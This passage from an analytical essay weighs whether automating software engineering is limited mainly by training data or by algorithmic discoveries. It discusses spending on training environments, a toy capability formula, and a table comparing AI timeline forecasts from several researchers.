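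*CodeMidas* shows that careful filtering can reduce this disadvantage, but its agents had working code to test against. They could not have reliably answered whether the subscription company should allow several plans per customer, because no existing program contains the answer. Automation therefore lowers the price of the tasks that are already easiest to obtain.

### What buyers' behaviour reveals

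Spending on training data shows that a company expects the next batch to pay for itself. Even a billion dollars of such purchases could come entirely from companies that think automating software engineering is mainly an algorithms problem. For example, if environments that teach database conversion cost $1 million and an AI company expects the improved agent to bring in $3 million, it should buy them even if its researchers are certain that the agent will never learn to choose a good schema.

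Low spending on data would be just as ambiguous. Millidge notes that companies spend much less on data than on computing power, which could mean that extra data is worth less to them or that they cannot find enough good data to buy. Patel and Han suggest comparing what companies spend on data, computing power and researchers. This would indicate how much companies currently value each, but not whether they could buy the data needed to automate the last part of an engineer's job.

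How purchases change over time would be more informative. If skills transfer well, a company that has already bought environments for ten kinds of office work should need fewer for the eleventh. If it needs just as many each time, its models are learning each job almost separately. A contributor to the discussion of *We run out of data in 2028-2031* also asks what it would cost to give every major job the attention that coding now gets, how far AI will reduce that cost, and whether models generalise more widely as their training becomes more varied. The contributor notes that it is hard to measure how far models generalise because companies are secretive about their training data.

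### What each view implies for dates

If the problem is mainly data, a forecaster can estimate how much data is missing and how quickly companies can produce it. By the earlier estimate, Mechanize's ten thousand years of practice would take about 44,000 engineer-years to prepare. Five thousand engineers would need about nine years, or just over two if AI made each of them four times as productive. The inputs are very uncertain, but anyone could track the growing stock of tasks and revise the date.

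If automating software engineering is mainly an algorithms problem, progress depends on a discovery. Suppose researchers have a 10% chance each year of finding a method that learns from a few dozen examples. They would reach even odds of success after about 6.6 years, and there would be a 35% chance that they still had not found one after ten. After five years without a result, their chance of success in the next year would still be 10%. Progress could be fast after the discovery, and Forethought expects that companies could then gather the remaining data in a few months.

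Neither pattern is certain. Greenblatt pointed out to Patel and Han that automated researchers could test different datasets by experiment, so progress in data might accelerate as AI takes over more research. A discovery might also pay off slowly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme case, in which A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training:

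capability = min(A, T) × T

If T is 20 and A is 10, capability is 10 × 20 = 200. Raising A a hundredfold, to 1,000, only doubles capability to 20 × 20 = 400, because there is too little computing power to use the better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues add that such an invention may look unimpressive in small tests, so researchers could overlook it. A method that learns from few examples need not behave this way, but the transformer seems to have.

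A new method may have sped up recent progress. Ho and colleagues found that the capabilities of leading models began to rise almost twice as fast around April 2024. Extending the trend in September 2024 would have given a slightly low forecast for the following year, when reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, set all the records. But the estimated acceleration began months before the first of these models. The statistical method also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none. Millidge calls RL with verifiable rewards the main real advance in algorithms of this period, but says it worked only because better data had already made models good enough to succeed sometimes.

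### Forecasts and their assumptions

Ho and colleagues extend the trend in capabilities to October 2028 and convert the result into a METR time horizon of 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. They call this a naive forecast because it does not model what drives the trend and would fail if, for example, computing power grew more slowly. The table compares it with three forecasts mentioned earlier.

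| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Date | Assumption about data or methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | December 2025 | AI completes half of tasks that take a person 17 weeks | October 2028 | None, beyond the trend continuing |
| Greenblatt | September 2025 | Agents complete 24-hour tasks with 80% reliability | About 2028 | Better environments are already part of the trend |
| Patel | June 2025 | AI learns on the job as well as a person | Even odds by 2032 | Learning methods must improve |
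| Erdil and Besiroglu | April 2025 | Human-level AI across most work | 2045 or later | Better data and environments can be enough |

These dates refer to different events, so several of the forecasts could be right. An agent could reach a 17-week horizon on tasks with clear tests and still need an engineer to decide what the program should do. None of the four gives a date for full automation of software engineering.

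Estimates of past progress can also shift a forecast by many years. According to Epoch AI, a well-known model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra gave a median date of around 2050 for human-level AI. That may have been more than a decade too late, because she underestimated how fast the required computing power was falling. Her later estimates moved to the 2030s. But Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* warns that past rates of progress may be a poor guide if the gains came from inventions that work better at larger scale, since such gains depend on computing power continuing to grow.

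Whether forecasters see the problem as one of data or algorithms does not determine the date they predict either. Erdil and Besiroglu, who thought data could be enough, gave the latest date in the table.
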